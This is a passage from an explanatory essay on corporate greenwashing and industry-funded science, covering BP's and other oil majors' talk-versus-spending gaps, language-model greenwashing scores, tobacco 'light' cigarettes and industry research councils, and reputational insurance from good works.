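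The effect probably depends on the kind of rule. A fine for misleading claims could well lead more firms to stay silent, since silence is the safe choice. Delmas and Burbano recommend a law that requires every firm to publish the same figures, which would prevent firms from staying silent.

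## Comparing what companies say with what they spend and emit

Where the law doesn't require every firm to publish the same figures, people who suspect greenwashing have to find other evidence. Researchers often look for a talk-performance gap, a measured difference between how much a firm says about a goal and how well it performs on that goal. Kim and Lyon could check electric utilities' claims against fuel records, but oil companies tend to make vaguer claims. If an oil company says it is moving "beyond petroleum", researchers can't check this with a single number. They have tried capital spending, oil production and pollution incidents, but these measures can lead to different conclusions about the same company.

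### BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign

In 2000 the oil company BP Amoco adopted a green, white and yellow sunburst as its logo and began calling itself "bp: beyond petroleum". According to Beder's *bp*, the company chose lower-case letters because focus groups found them friendlier. Newsday put the budget for the advertising and public relations campaign at $200 million. One billboard read "Solar, natural gas, wind, hydrogen. And oh yes, oil." The campaign ran until 2008, according to the American Economic Association.

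Murphy (2002), in *Is BP Beyond Petroleum?*, reported that BP had invested more than $200 million in solar power over six years, roughly the budget of the campaign, and had built up an 18 percent share of the market. The Independent's *Does BP mean 'Burning the Planet'?* reported that BP also planned to double its solar investment to $500 million over three years. BP may therefore have ended up spending more on solar power than on the campaign.

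BP could truthfully describe itself as one of the world's leading solar companies because it had bought nearly a fifth of the solar industry. But the industry was still small, and the amount BP spent did little to change the world's second-largest oil company. Anyone measuring a talk-performance gap has to decide what to compare the spending with. The slogan "beyond petroleum" was about BP as a whole, so it is fairer to compare its solar spending with the rest of its business than with other solar companies.

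### Four oil companies from 2009 to 2020

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, made that comparison for four companies whose products account for more than 10 percent of the world's carbon emissions since 1965. They covered the years 2009 to 2020 and worked in three steps:

1. They counted 39 keywords, such as "net zero" and "solar", in each company's annual reports and divided by the length of the report.
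2. They scored each company every year on 25 indicators. Fourteen were pledges or disclosures, such as stating support for carbon pricing, and 11 were actions, such as producing less oil and gas because of climate change. A company got +1 for advancing the goal, −1 for contradicting it and 0 if they found no evidence either way. Others have since scored AI companies' commitments in a similar way.
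3. They collected figures on production, earnings, reserves, sales and capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as oil wells and wind farms.

| Findings of Li and colleagues | BP | Shell | Chevron | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk in annual reports | Climate terms rose from 22 mentions in 2009 to 326 in 2020 | "Renewable" rose from 3 mentions to 91 | "Climate" appeared only 45 times in 12 years | Little about climate change or a transition |
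| First pledge of net-zero emissions by 2050 | 2019 | 2020 | None | None |
| Low-carbon share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Over 2% | 1.33% | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Oil and gas extraction's share of capital spending | 67% in 2020 | 65% in 2020 | 85% in 2019 | 70–90% from 2016 to 2020 |
| Oil and gas production over the period | Rose | Rose | Rose | Fell from 4.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 3.8 million in 2020 |

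Pledges multiplied after 2016, especially at BP and Shell, but in most years each company scored lower for actions than for pledges. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero for actions. BP and Shell sometimes contradicted their own pledges. In its 2019 annual report, BP pledged to shift investment away from fossil fuels, yet that year it gained access to another 58,000 square kilometres for exploration. Shell said it would stop exploring in new areas after 2025, and Li and colleagues suspect the deadline led it to explore faster beforehand.

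Shell also promised to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020. It published a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion, just under the promised range. BP had the most renewable generating capacity of the four companies, but only about 2,000 megawatts, as much as two large gas-fired power plants.

Li and colleagues conclude that none of the four companies was making a transition to clean energy and that accusations of greenwashing were well-founded. The spending evidence supports these conclusions but is incomplete. None of the companies regularly published its clean energy investments, so the low-carbon shares in the table come from outside estimates that stop in 2018 and give only a total for the whole period. ExxonMobil's keyword counts are also unreliable because it published only a short summary report in every year but 2020, which made each keyword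 a larger share of the text.

The scores for action are generous, so they probably understate the gap between pledges and actions. Only four of the 11 actions concern what a company did with its money or its oil. Five consist of having a detailed plan, and a company could earn two more points by joining an industry climate group and disclosing how much it invested in clean energy.

A company with a large gap between its words and actions may still do more than its peers. BP spent the largest share of its budget on clean energy, but was also the most open to a charge of greenwashing because it promised so much more than the others. ExxonMobil, which had long cast doubt on climate change in public while its own scientists projected it, promised little and so had less to live up to. Yet it was the only one of the four whose production fell steadily. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to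 market conditions, not climate policy. That matters for judging ExxonMobil's intentions, but leaving oil in the ground avoids the same emissions whatever the reason.

The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, the industry group to which all four companies belong, says its members cut greenhouse gas emissions from their own oil and gas extraction by 25 percent between 2017 and 2024, according to the trade journal JPT. Li and colleagues left such figures out of their scores because, they argued, emissions per barrel fall anyway as technology improves, and total emissions mostly depend on how much a company produces. The industry's figure also excludes what customers emit when they burn the fuel, so a company can report lower emissions without moving any closer to leaving the oil business.

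### What happened to the money after 2020

Most of the pledges date from 2017 or later, and energy projects take years to build. A gap between pledges and spending measured in 2020 might have reflected only that delay.

For a few years, oil and gas companies' low-carbon spending seemed to be catching up with what they said. The law firm CMS reported that their investment in renewables and the energy transition had tripled since its first survey in 2019. But low-carbon spending by seven of the largest companies fell from about $24 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *Oil majors reduce low‑carbon spending to invest in hydrocarbons* (2026), which took the figures from a brokerage, Equirus Securities. The figures probably come originally from the research firm BloombergNEF, because Holder's *Oil and gas majors slashed low carbon spending by 65 per cent* credits it with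 finding a fall of that size at seven companies in the same year, which matches the drop from $24 billion to $8.3 billion.

The direction of spending in 2025 is clearer than the amount, because the totals depend heavily on which companies and projects each source counts. BloombergNEF found that spending by a wider group of companies fell from $38 billion to $25.7 billion (Semenova, *Oil and gas companies have cut spending on environmental projects by 30%*). CMS gives $19.6 billion for 16 companies in 2024, which is less than the $24 billion attributed to only seven. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative gives $30 billion for its members that year, including acquisitions and research.

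BP's retreat was especially abrupt. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that in late February 2025 the company announced a "fundamentally reset" strategy and raised its planned oil and gas spending by nearly 20 percent, to $10 billion a year. It cut planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year, to at most $2 billion. According to the news agency Trend, low-emissions energy would get 10 to 15 percent of BP's capital budget by 2030, down from the 50 percent it had previously announced. BP had said in 2020 that it would gradually reduce its oil and gas production, but it now planned to increase it to 2.4 million barrels a day by 2030, according to The Daily Climate's *Oil companies scale back renewable goals while boosting fossil fuel production*.

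ExxonMobil also cut its low-carbon spending plans, from $30 billion to $20 billion, in December 2025. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, blamed weak customer demand and less supportive government policies, according to Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025). By August 2026, all seven companies that the consultancy Rystad Energy tracks had cut their plans. Together they expect to spend over $30 billion less on low-carbon projects up to 2028 than they planned in 2023, according to Rystad's *The $30 billion retreat* (2026).

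The whole industry retreated, so BP could have done the same without acting in bad faith. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie wrote at the time of BP's reset that low-carbon projects offered oil and gas investors too little reward for the risk.

### Whether BP meant it

BP's accounts are also evidence against the simplest charge, that its green strategy was only talk. A company takes a write-down, or impairment charge, when it decides that an asset is worth less than the value recorded in its accounts. BP wrote down $4.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, mostly in its transition and biogas businesses, according to S&P Global. In October 2026 it forecast another $3 billion to $4.5 billion in write-downs for the third quarter, again mainly on low-carbon businesses (Norman 2026, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*).

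BP's two charges total at least $7 billion. Part of that is unrelated to low-carbon energy, but a company can only write down assets it has paid for, so BP must have put billions of dollars into businesses it had told the public it would build. BP therefore differs from the firms in Westphal and Zajac's research that adopted incentive plans but never made an award under them.

But the write-downs do not settle whether BP misled people. They concern recent investments, so they are not evidence about the advertisements of the 2000s. They also don't show how firmly BP intended to keep to its strategy if returns disappointed. Nick Wayth, who worked at BP for more than 20 years and helped take it into solar and offshore wind, said investors expected renewable energy to earn as much as oil and gas did. He wasn't sure the effort was doomed, but thought it was always going to be very hard, CleanTechnica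 reported. Murray Auchincloss, BP's chief executive at the time of the reset, said the company had gone too far, too fast, Fortune reported.

These remarks suggest that BP's promise depended on low-carbon energy paying nearly as well as oil. Investors probably understood this, but a driver who chose BP because of its green reputation may not have. The executives may have meant what they said in 2020 and still left the public with a false idea of how firm the commitment was.

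### Teaching a computer to recognize green talk

Li and colleagues analyzed four companies, using one annual report per company per year. To compare thousands of companies, researchers need software that can reliably identify green talk.

Counting keywords is the simplest method, but it ignores context. "We have a very good business climate" contains the word "climate" but has nothing to do with the environment. Many researchers study earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with investors and analysts. On one such call, the chief executive of NextEra Energy, an American utility, explained that weak winds had reduced profits from its wind farms. A count of the word "wind" would record this as green talk, although the chief executive was reporting bad news.

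Language models handle context better. BERT, a model from 2018, learned English by predicting hidden words in billions of words of text, so it represents "climate" differently in "business climate" and "climate change". Researchers can then train it further on hand-labelled sentences so that it can label new ones.

Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on text about climate change, to find the climate commitments in companies' reports. Their "cheap talk" index is the share of those commitments that are vague. "We are committed to a greener future" is vague, while "we will cut emissions from our plants by 30 percent by 2030" is specific. A company whose report contained 40 commitments, 28 of them vague, would score 0.70.

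Bingler and colleagues found that companies with vaguer climate promises tended to have faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Vague promises therefore seem to be a warning sign, though not proof of deceit. A fast-growing company may struggle to commit to a numerical target and may also pollute more because it is growing.

The index measures how specific a promise is, not whether the company keeps it. Shell's promise to spend $1 billion to $2 billion a year on renewables was specific, so it would have improved Shell's score even though Shell fell short in the only year for which it published a figure.

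### Subtracting performance from talk

*Corporate Greenwashing, Firm Performance, and CEO Incentives* (2024), a draft paper, brings performance into the score. It covers 4,060 American companies and 107,464 earnings calls. The calculation for each company and year goes like this:

1. A version of BERT trained on financial text, called FinBERT, picks out the sentences in which executives speak favorably about their own company's environmental efforts or results.
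2. The number of these sentences in an average call, divided by the total number of sentences, gives the company's talk intensity.
3. Companies that engaged in any green talk that year get a percentile rank, with the most talkative at the top.
4. All companies also get a percentile rank for environmental incidents, such as pollution or waste, with the most incidents at the top. The counts come from RepRisk, a data firm that searches more than 100,000 public sources for bad news about companies.
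5. The score is talk minus performance. Since more incidents mean worse performance, the incident rank counts as negative performance, and subtracting a negative number means adding it:

Score = (talk percentile + incident percentile) ÷ 100

The score runs from 0 to 2. A company with no green talk gets 0, however much it pollutes. The following table shows two invented companies as examples.

| Invented example | Alder Power | Birch Foods |
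|---|---|---|
| Green sentences in an average call | 8 of 400 | 2 of 400 |
| Talk intensity | 2% | 0.5% |
| Talk percentile | 90 | 30 |
| Environmental incidents that year | 14 | 1 |
| Incident percentile | 85 | 40 |
| Score | (90 + 85) ÷ 100 = **1.75** | (30 + 40) ÷ 100 = **0.70** |

Alder talks a lot about the environment and has a bad record, so it deserves its high score. The formula works less well in other cases. If Alder cut its incidents to the 10th percentile and kept talking as before, its score would be (90 + 10) ÷ 100, or 1.00. A company at the 10th percentile for talk and the 90th for incidents would also score 1.00. Neither would be an obvious greenwasher, because Alder would be telling the truth about a good record and the other company would be saying little about a bad one.

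The quiet polluter could also lower its score from 1.00 to 0, the best possible, by no longer mentioning the environment, while polluting as much as before.

### How well the software hears

FinBERT classified 90 percent of its test sentences correctly, but its flags would probably be less reliable in ordinary use. Six of the paper's co-authors first labelled 4,000 randomly chosen climate sentences and judged only 17 percent to be green talk. To give the model more examples to learn from, they added sentences likely to contain green talk and dropped some of the others, raising the share to 35 percent. Tested on this richer mixture, the model identified 88 percent of the green talk and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the rest. If those error rates held in the original mixture, about three in ten flagged sentences would be false alarms.

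Mistakes like these matter because green talk is rare. The model found 16,128 such sentences, at most about one for every seven calls. A company's rank, and whether it gets an automatic zero, may therefore depend on a few sentences.

The model found green talk mostly where one would expect it, in the prepared presentations that open the calls. These presentations contained about 86 percent of the green talk but only 39 percent of all sentences. Executives evidently brought up their environmental efforts much more often than analysts asked about them.

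### What the scores predict

Companies with higher scores later had more environmental incidents and more enforcement actions from the US Environmental Protection Agency, but did not produce more green patents. *Corporate Greenwashing, Firm Performance, and CEO Incentives* treats these results as evidence that the measure works.

The result on incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score already includes the current year's incidents, and a company that has many in one year will probably have many in the next. The enforcement actions are a better check because they come from a regulator, not from RepRisk. But a score based on pollution alone might have predicted them about as well. To show that the talk matters, researchers would need to compare companies with similar pollution records and see whether those that talked more did worse afterwards.

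The financial results are open to the same doubt. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with share returns about 0.09 percentage points lower over the five days after a call, and with a return on assets 0.9 percentage points lower the following year. Greenwashing might explain these lower returns, but so might the fines and clean-up costs of heavy pollution.

Pollution alone doesn't easily explain the findings on reputation. Companies with higher scores got *better* environmental ratings from three agencies that advise investors. Their chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs, at least after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. This fits the idea that managers may gain from greenwashing even when shareholders don't.

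Bingler and colleagues, by contrast, found that cheap talk was associated with worse publicity. Both results can be true. Rating agencies rely partly on what companies publish about themselves, while journalists can look for what companies leave out. The two indices also measure different kinds of talk, so neither result is a direct test of the other.

### Relative ranks and moving targets

A percentile only compares a company with others in the same year, so no score would change if every company that already spoke about the environment doubled its green talk, or if every company halved its incidents. Researchers can use the scores to find companies that stand out, but not to judge whether greenwashing across the economy is getting better or worse.

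*Corporate Greenwashing, Firm Performance, and CEO Incentives* reports that the overall level of greenwashing rose markedly after the Paris agreement. But because talk is ranked by percentile, the average among companies that engage in green talk stays close to 50. The rise must therefore come mainly from companies that had been silent and began to talk, or from a shift in talk toward companies with more incidents. A company that starts to discuss the environment after a major climate agreement is not necessarily greenwashing.

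RepRisk's incident counts are hard for a company to manipulate, which is their main advantage over ratings that draw on companies' own reports. But they include only incidents that someone noticed and published. A famous company with a minor spill may get more coverage than an obscure one with a serious leak, and would then look like the worse greenwasher even if both had talked equally about the environment.

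Companies have a reason to tailor their writing to any measure that investors or regulators take seriously, and there is good evidence that they do this with other measures. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial reports. Sean Cao and colleagues later found that companies whose reports were often downloaded by machines began to avoid those words after the list came out.

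A company could do the same with green talk. It could game a keyword count by repeating "net zero". It could lower its cheap talk score by replacing a vague promise with a precise target for 2045, which nobody could check for two decades. It could also avoid the earnings-call measure by moving its boasts to television advertisements, which the software doesn't analyze.

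## Tobacco's safer-cigarette claims and industry-funded science

In the early 1950s, American cigarette makers faced growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. They began selling filtered and later "light" cigarettes, which seemed less dangerous, and funded research that they said would help establish whether smoking was dangerous at all. Historians and courts know an unusual amount about what the companies were thinking because lawsuits made millions of their internal documents public.

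### How a "light" cigarette got a low score

Manufacturers started adding cellulose-acetate filters in the 1950s. Laboratories tested cigarettes with smoking machines, which take puffs of a fixed size and measure the tar (the sticky residue of the smoke), nicotine and carbon monoxide. Filtered cigarettes gave lower readings, and at first this looked like progress. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine in their smoke were probably less harmful, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*.

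From the late 1960s, manufacturers also put tiny holes in the paper around the filter. Air entering through the holes dilutes the smoke, so the machine used to test cigarettes collects less tar from each puff. Companies sold cigarettes with low readings as "light", "mild" or "low tar".

The machine takes the same puff from every cigarette, but smokers who get less nicotine than they are used to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, or smoke more cigarettes a day. Researchers call this compensation. Many smokers also block some of the holes with their fingers or mouths.

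Suppose half of each puff from a light cigarette is air from the holes in the filter. If a smoker covers some of the holes, so that only a quarter of the puff is air, and takes puffs a third larger than the testing machine's, the smoker gets as much smoke as from a regular cigarette.

| Invented example | Regular cigarette in the machine | Light cigarette in the machine | Light cigarette smoked by a person |
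|---|---|---|---|
| Size of puff | 30 ml | 30 ml | 40 ml |
| Share of puff that is air from the holes | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Smoke in the puff | 30 ml | 15 ml | 30 ml |

Even a smoker who leaves every ventilation hole open may get more smoke than the rating implies. Laboratories measure ventilation at an airflow of 17.5 millilitres a second, but people tend to draw harder than that. *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes* explains that when air flows faster, a smaller share of the puff usually comes in through the holes.

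Measurements of smokers fit this account. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* used American health surveys from 2007 to 2012 and found no difference between smokers of high-tar and low-tar brands in levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine measures exposure to nicotine, not tar, so this is only indirect evidence about cancer.

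The direct evidence comes from epidemiological studies. Some suggested that low-tar cigarettes did less damage, but these are hard to interpret because people who choose them may also look after their health in other ways. Based on both toxicology and epidemiology, *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* reports no significant benefit from light cigarettes for lung cancer, heart disease or chronic lung disease.

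According to the same paper, companies marketed light cigarettes as an alternative to quitting for smokers who were worried about their health. Light cigarettes therefore left smokers who would otherwise have quit worse off.

### What the companies knew

William Farone, research director at Philip Morris from 1977 to 1984, later testified for smokers who were suing the company. He said that even before he was hired, its researchers had studied what happened when people switched to light cigarettes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth*. Testimony from one side's witness is not the best evidence, but a federal court reached a similar view after hearing both sides.

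In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organizations for fraud under an anti-racketeering law. The trial lasted about nine months and included 84 witnesses. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. According to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, she found that they had distorted the truth about light cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting. She banned brand descriptions such as "light", "low tar" and "mild".

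Early on, a company could have honestly believed that low-tar cigarettes were safer, since the Public Health Service did. Around 1970 the National Cancer Institute was trying to develop a less hazardous cigarette and invited tobacco companies to join the planning committee. The institute assumed that the companies wanted safer cigarettes too, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The case against the companies is that they kept marketing low-tar cigarettes as safer after they had reason to know this was false.

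### A test that leaves out the smoker

Light cigarettes did release less tar into the machine, so nobody had to falsify the readings. Those readings would have been good evidence of safety if people smoked the way machines do, or if manufacturers had lowered them by making the smoke itself less toxic. But ventilation mostly increased how much air the machine drew in, and smokers could undo that by covering the vents with their fingers and inhaling more deeply.

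A good score on a standard test is weak evidence of safety if a designer can improve the score without reducing the harm, or if people use the product differently from the testers. Nobody can detect these problems from the score alone, so tobacco researchers had to measure smokers instead of cigarettes, and then wait to see who became ill.

Governments built machine tests of cigarette smoke into public information and law. Australian authorities published tar readings from 1967, and packets carried them until 2006. The readings came from a procedure that the industry favored and that imitates human smoking poorly, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*. The European Union limits each cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and filter ventilation is one of the main ways manufacturers comply. This is a means-ends gap, in which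 manufacturers obey the rule but smokers gain little or nothing from it.

Banning the misleading words didn't remove the impression that these cigarettes were safer either. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *"Light" and "Low-Tar" Cigarettes* (2010) notes that the EU's ban even covered trademarks, so Japan Tobacco could no longer sell its "Mild Seven" brand there. But diluted smoke feels smoother, and smokers tend to take smoothness as a sign of less harm. In countries that banned words like "light", companies used "smooth" or white, silver or gold packs instead, according to *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations*.

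### The Frank Statement

On December 15, 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, two studies had just linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry's survival. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, by the historian Allan Brandt, recounts that they turned to Hill & Knowlton, an already highly influential public relations firm. The firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In a memo that month, Hill & Knowlton called the industry's situation "a serious problem of public relations".

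The result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that appeared in more than 400 newspapers on January 4, 1954. It was intended to reach 43 million Americans, according to an annotated copy headed *Jan. 4, 1954*. The 14 sponsors were tobacco companies and associations of growers and warehouses. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and that they put their customers' health above every other consideration in their business.

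They also made commitments that outsiders could later check. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run its research, and a board of scientists with no stake in the cigarette industry would advise on it.

According to the advertisement, the authorities did not agree on what caused lung cancer. This was not a plain lie in 1954, as Kessler accepted in her judgment that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a report linking smoking to disease. But she also found that the companies had recognized the growing evidence internally before then while denying it in public, and that they continued to deny it for decades afterwards.

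### Who chose the research

The Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, did set up a scientific board. By 1994 the Council had awarded more than $220 million to over 1,380 research projects.

Some of the money bypassed the board. In 1994 James Glenn, who headed the Council, told a congressional subcommittee that it had awarded grants for "special projects" at the request of industry lawyers, who wanted research that would help the companies in future lawsuits. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), he said the Council handled these grants because it was good at administering them. The lawyers also had their own research accounts, which Kessler covers in a separate part of her judgment.

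Kessler thought lawyers were central to the whole scheme. In her introduction, which Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reproduces, she wrote that they told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, and vetted papers before publication. They also found friendly scientific witnesses, supported them with grants, and often hid the witnesses' ties to the industry.

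The share of the research that concerned smoking and disease is hard to measure exactly, but people in and around the industry thought it was very small. A 1958 document from the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers complained that the board was supporting, "almost without exception", projects not directly related to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the research as "diffuse and of a broad, basic nature" and not designed to test the case against cigarettes. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes both remarks. Liggett did not sponsor the Frank Statement, so it may have had less reason than its rivals to defend the Committee. The law firm's view is harder to dismiss, and it fits the list of research areas that Clarence Cook Little, the Committee's scientific director, set out in 1959, with heredity first.

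Both kinds of decoupling occurred here. The lawyers' special projects created a policy-practice gap because they broke the companies' promise that independent scientists would advise on the research. The rest of the programme had a means-ends gap because the board's scientists awarded real grants, but the work was unlikely to answer the question smokers had been told it would address.

### Sound research and an open question

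The grants were useful to the companies even when the science was good. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who did public relations for the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, wrote an internal memo about its strategy over the previous two decades. According to SourceWatch, he described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging objective scientific research as the only way to settle the matter.

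Panzer was discussing a campaign to persuade people that something other than smoking might explain the illnesses. The campaign would suggest that smokers might differ from nonsmokers in heredity, lifestyle or stress, or that the causes might include air pollution and viruses. Even sound research on these possibilities could help a company, which could point to another possible cause if a study found that heredity affects cancer, or say that more research was needed if the study found nothing.

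Smoking can be one of several causes of a disease, and it may still have made a person with an inherited weakness ill. Pointing to other causes or to heredity is therefore not a good argument that smoking is safe. Tobacco companies could let readers overlook this without publishing any false results. Critics now raise a similar worry about technology companies that fund research on AI ethics.

In 1988 Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, called the Council "nothing but a hoax" and said it was set up with no intention of seeking or publishing the truth, according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*. This seems too sweeping a description of the grants. A trial document posted by the US Department of Justice has a section on citations of the Council's research by the Surgeon General and the Food and Drug Administration, which suggests that some of it was respectable. Kessler's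 description of the Committee as "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" fits the evidence better, since a body can serve public relations by funding good work on the wrong subject.

Other industry research more openly favored the companies. Early studies of secondhand smoke by people with ties to the industry overwhelmingly concluded that it was harmless, according to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*. Kessler found that over about fifty years, different companies at different times had suppressed, concealed and ended scientific research and destroyed documents, as quoted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009). That finding makes the public grants for research on heredity look much less generous, because funding such work while hiding damaging research amounts to selective disclosure across the industry.

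A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council, and Kessler's judgment barred American tobacco companies from re-creating it in any form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009. But an earlier ruling had stopped her from making the companies give up past profits, because the racketeering law allowed only remedies that would prevent future wrongdoing.

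### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Derek Yach, who had once led the World Health Organization's work against tobacco, announced a new charity called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its money came from Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States. *Heated tobacco products* recounts that the company pledged $80 million a year for 12 years, almost $1 billion in total. At the time, the company was also introducing products that heat tobacco without burning it.

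Many people in public health saw the foundation as a repeat of the Council for Tobacco Research. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said their schools would not work with it. The World Health Organization turned down an offer to cooperate and urged governments to do the same, according to *Public health round-up*.

The foundation's defenders argue for harm reduction, which means lowering the damage from a habit that people will not or cannot give up. Most of the harm from cigarettes comes from burning tobacco, not from nicotine, so a smoker who can't quit nicotine would be better off getting it from a product that doesn't burn. On this view, someone should study which products help smokers switch and tell doctors the results, and a tobacco company's money can fund that work as well as anyone else's.

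The US Food and Drug Administration has given the argument support. By July 2026 it had allowed 20 ZYN products, nicotine pouches placed under the lip, to carry the claim that switching to them from cigarettes lowers the risk of several smoking-related diseases. *Global Action Community Newsletters* (2026), published by the foundation Global Action to End Smoking, reported the decision. Philip Morris International owns ZYN and gains from the claim, but that doesn't make the claim false.

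Nicotine pouches differ from light cigarettes in that they produce no smoke, whereas ventilation in light cigarettes only diluted the smoke and left smokers free to inhale more of it. But the claimed benefit is for people who switch from cigarettes, so it still depends on how people use the product. Someone who uses pouches at work and smokes as much as before at home has little reason to expect the same benefit.

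Critics of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World mostly object to its industry funding. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the foundation a "legitimising veil" for giving industry money to sympathetic researchers. It also acknowledges that health bodies rejected the foundation because of its funding and its position as a proxy for the industry, rather than judging its specific arguments. In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, University of Bath researchers Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) compared the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with the ways earlier companies had influenced science. They found marked similarities, including the production of research favorable to the industry.

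This evidence is ambiguous. If most public health researchers refuse a foundation's money, those who accept it will mainly be people who already agree with its mission. The foundation's output would then look friendly to the industry even if its staff had sought a wider range of views. The boycott may still have been right, since an early partnership with leading universities would have given the company respectability it could have used whatever the research found.

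### The foundation in 2025 and 2026

The foundation said in 2023 that it would take no more money from tobacco companies, and in 2024 it became Global Action to End Smoking. It describes itself as an independent nonprofit that helps adults quit or "move down the continuum of risk". In September 2026 it announced a grant to the University of Chicago to help people quit smoking so that more of them can become living kidney donors.

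The foundation has not found a large new donor. STOP's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026), a brief by a group that monitors the tobacco industry, reports $5,821 in new contributions in 2025. The foundation is funded mainly by returns on money that Philip Morris International gave it earlier. Its chief executive, Clifford Douglas, who had a background in public health, left in June 2025, and its chief legal officer took over as president.

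| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 60 | 53 | 47 | 38 |
| Grant payments ($ millions) | 27.7 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 13.1 |

STOP suggests that more researchers may be refusing the foundation's money. But a foundation with no steady income would probably cut its grants anyway, to make its savings last.

About a fifth of the 2025 payments, $2.6 million, went to Knowledge-Action-Change, a British organization that promotes harm reduction and has received more than $13.5 million from the foundation since 2017. Another $435,000 supported smoke-free care in British mental health hospitals and may well do some good there.

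The foundation lives on its savings and doesn't have to please a donor for funding, so in that respect it is freer than the Council for Tobacco Research was. But it still supports some of the grantees it chose while Philip Morris International was funding it, and the company still profits when smokers switch to its newer products. To judge whether those products are safer, research by people with no connection to the company or the foundation would be a better guide than the foundation's grants or its critics' distrust.

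## Does a record of good works protect a company after a scandal?

A company that gives to charity may hope that people will judge it less harshly if something later goes wrong. Scholars call this protection reputational insurance. Goodwill the company has already earned leads people to blame bad luck rather than bad character, so they punish it less. If this works, a company has a reason to do good works even if they achieve little, and a cosmetic programme might protect it as well as a sincere one.

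### Godfrey's argument

The management scholar Paul Godfrey summed up the idea as "good deeds earn chits". Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, argues as follows:

1. People approve of a corporate gift if it fits their own values.
2. They also judge the motive. A gift earns "moral capital" only if they see it as a genuine expression of the company's character and not as an attempt to win favor.
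3. When a company does harm, people judge it much as criminal law would. They ask whether it had a guilty mind, meaning that it intended the harm, knew about it, or was negligent or reckless.
4. Moral capital works as character evidence. People who think well of the company are readier to believe that it was not at fault, so they punish it less.
5. Some of a company's most valuable assets, such as customers' trust and employees' commitment, depend on what people think of it. No ordinary insurer will cover them, partly because nobody can measure the loss.
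6. Moral capital protects these assets, so it is worth money to shareholders.

The second premise fails if people doubt the motive. In 1990 the telephone company AT&T stopped donating to Planned Parenthood under pressure from opponents of abortion. Supporters of abortion rights could conclude that the earlier gifts had never been sincere, and opponents had little reason to think AT&T now agreed with them. Godfrey thinks the company lost goodwill with both sides.

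Godfrey expects good works to help most when people have little other evidence of a company's character. Good works would not have saved Enron, whose misconduct was too obvious, and could also have made it look hypocritical.

Godfrey also works out how much a company should give. If the goodwill at risk is worth *L* and the chance of losing it is *α*, the company should pay a premium of *α* × *L*. In an invented example, a company with $500 million of goodwill and a 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year should spend $10 million a year on good works. If the chance were 4 percent, it should spend $20 million. Godfrey offers this as advice to managers, but if companies follow it, the most generous ones will include those most likely to do harm.

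### Share prices after lawsuits and recalls

*The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) tested the theory on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Programmes aimed at society at large gave some protection, but those aimed at a company's trading partners gave none. This fits the theory, since generosity to a company's own customers looks like ordinary business.

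In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan (2011) studied 184 product recalls by large American companies from 1991 to 2006. They used ratings from KLD, a research firm that scores companies for socially minded investors, to identify which companies did notable good and which did notable harm. They then compared each company's share price over the two days ending on the announcement day with the price they would have expected without the recall.

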